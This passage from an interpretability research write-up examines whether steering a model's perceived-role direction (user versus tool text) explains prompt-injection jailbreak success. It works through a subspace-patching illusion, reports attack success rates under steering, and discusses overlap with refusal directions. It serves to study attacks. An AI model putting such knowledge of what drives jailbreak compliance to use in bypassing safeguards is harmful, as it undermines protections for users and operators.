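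### When an intervention uses a route that attacks do not

Kirch and colleagues also treat the shifts in compliance as evidence that the features behind their probes drive jailbreaks. The shifts show that changing activations along a direction can change compliance, but ordinary attacks may change it in another way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a subspace patch can mislead in this way. Their example needs two coordinates. Here, let the first distinguish user-sounding text from tool-sounding text, and suppose that nothing later in the network reads it. Let the second make the model comply when it is active, and suppose that it stays at zero for both kinds of text. The activations are then

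user-sounding text: (1, 0)

tool-sounding text: (−1, 0)

Now patch from the first into the second along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the texts is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2. The patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Patching along v has changed the compliance coordinate from 0 to 1, and the model complies. This coordinate causes the change in behaviour, but it never differs between the two kinds of text. Makelov and colleagues call it a dormant direction. v separates the texts because of a different coordinate, which has no effect on behaviour. An experimenter who saw only that v separates the texts and that patching along it changes behaviour would wrongly conclude that v carries the role information behind the attack.

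In a real model's MLP activations, Makelov and colleagues found a trained direction that seemed to encode the position of names in a sentence, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the task. In the residual stream, they found a direction that did encode this information faithfully, and they confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' interpretation of the MLP result.

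The result depends heavily on how experimenters choose the direction. In the example, a difference of means gives (1, 0), and patching along it correctly leaves behaviour unchanged. The CAMBRIA vector is a difference of means in the residual stream, so it is relatively unlikely to produce a misleading effect at its natural length. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most is more likely to find the diagonal. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this with a popular method that trains a direction to produce a chosen answer. On a movie-review task in a small Qwen model, patching the trained direction just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching the entire activation. Most such excesses disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole input.

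Comparing role steering with actual changes to the frame or style gives a practical limit for steering. If steering raises attack success by more than those changes do, at least part of its effect does not come from reproducing the attack. There is no obvious excess in the published numbers. Steering reached nearly 80% success, close to the 70% that Ye and colleagues report for commands with the highest Userness, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of frames.

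Overlap with other directions is a more likely problem. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites evidence that steering vectors for various properties can change jailbreak success because they partly align with a refusal direction. A role vector could do the same. On gpt-oss-20b, the model where role steering works, *CounterSteer* reports a substantial cosine between the role axis and the direction derived from behaviour. Perhaps perceived role is what drives behaviour in that model, or perhaps pushing along the role axis works because it also pushes along the other one. An experimenter could remove the shared part before steering:

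v′ = v − (v·r)r

where r is the behavioural direction with length 1. If v′ still raised attack success at its natural strength and a layout vector of the same length did not, the overlap would no longer be a good explanation. If v′ did nothing, the result would be ambiguous, because a model might represent "a user is asking" and "do what this says" along nearly the same direction.
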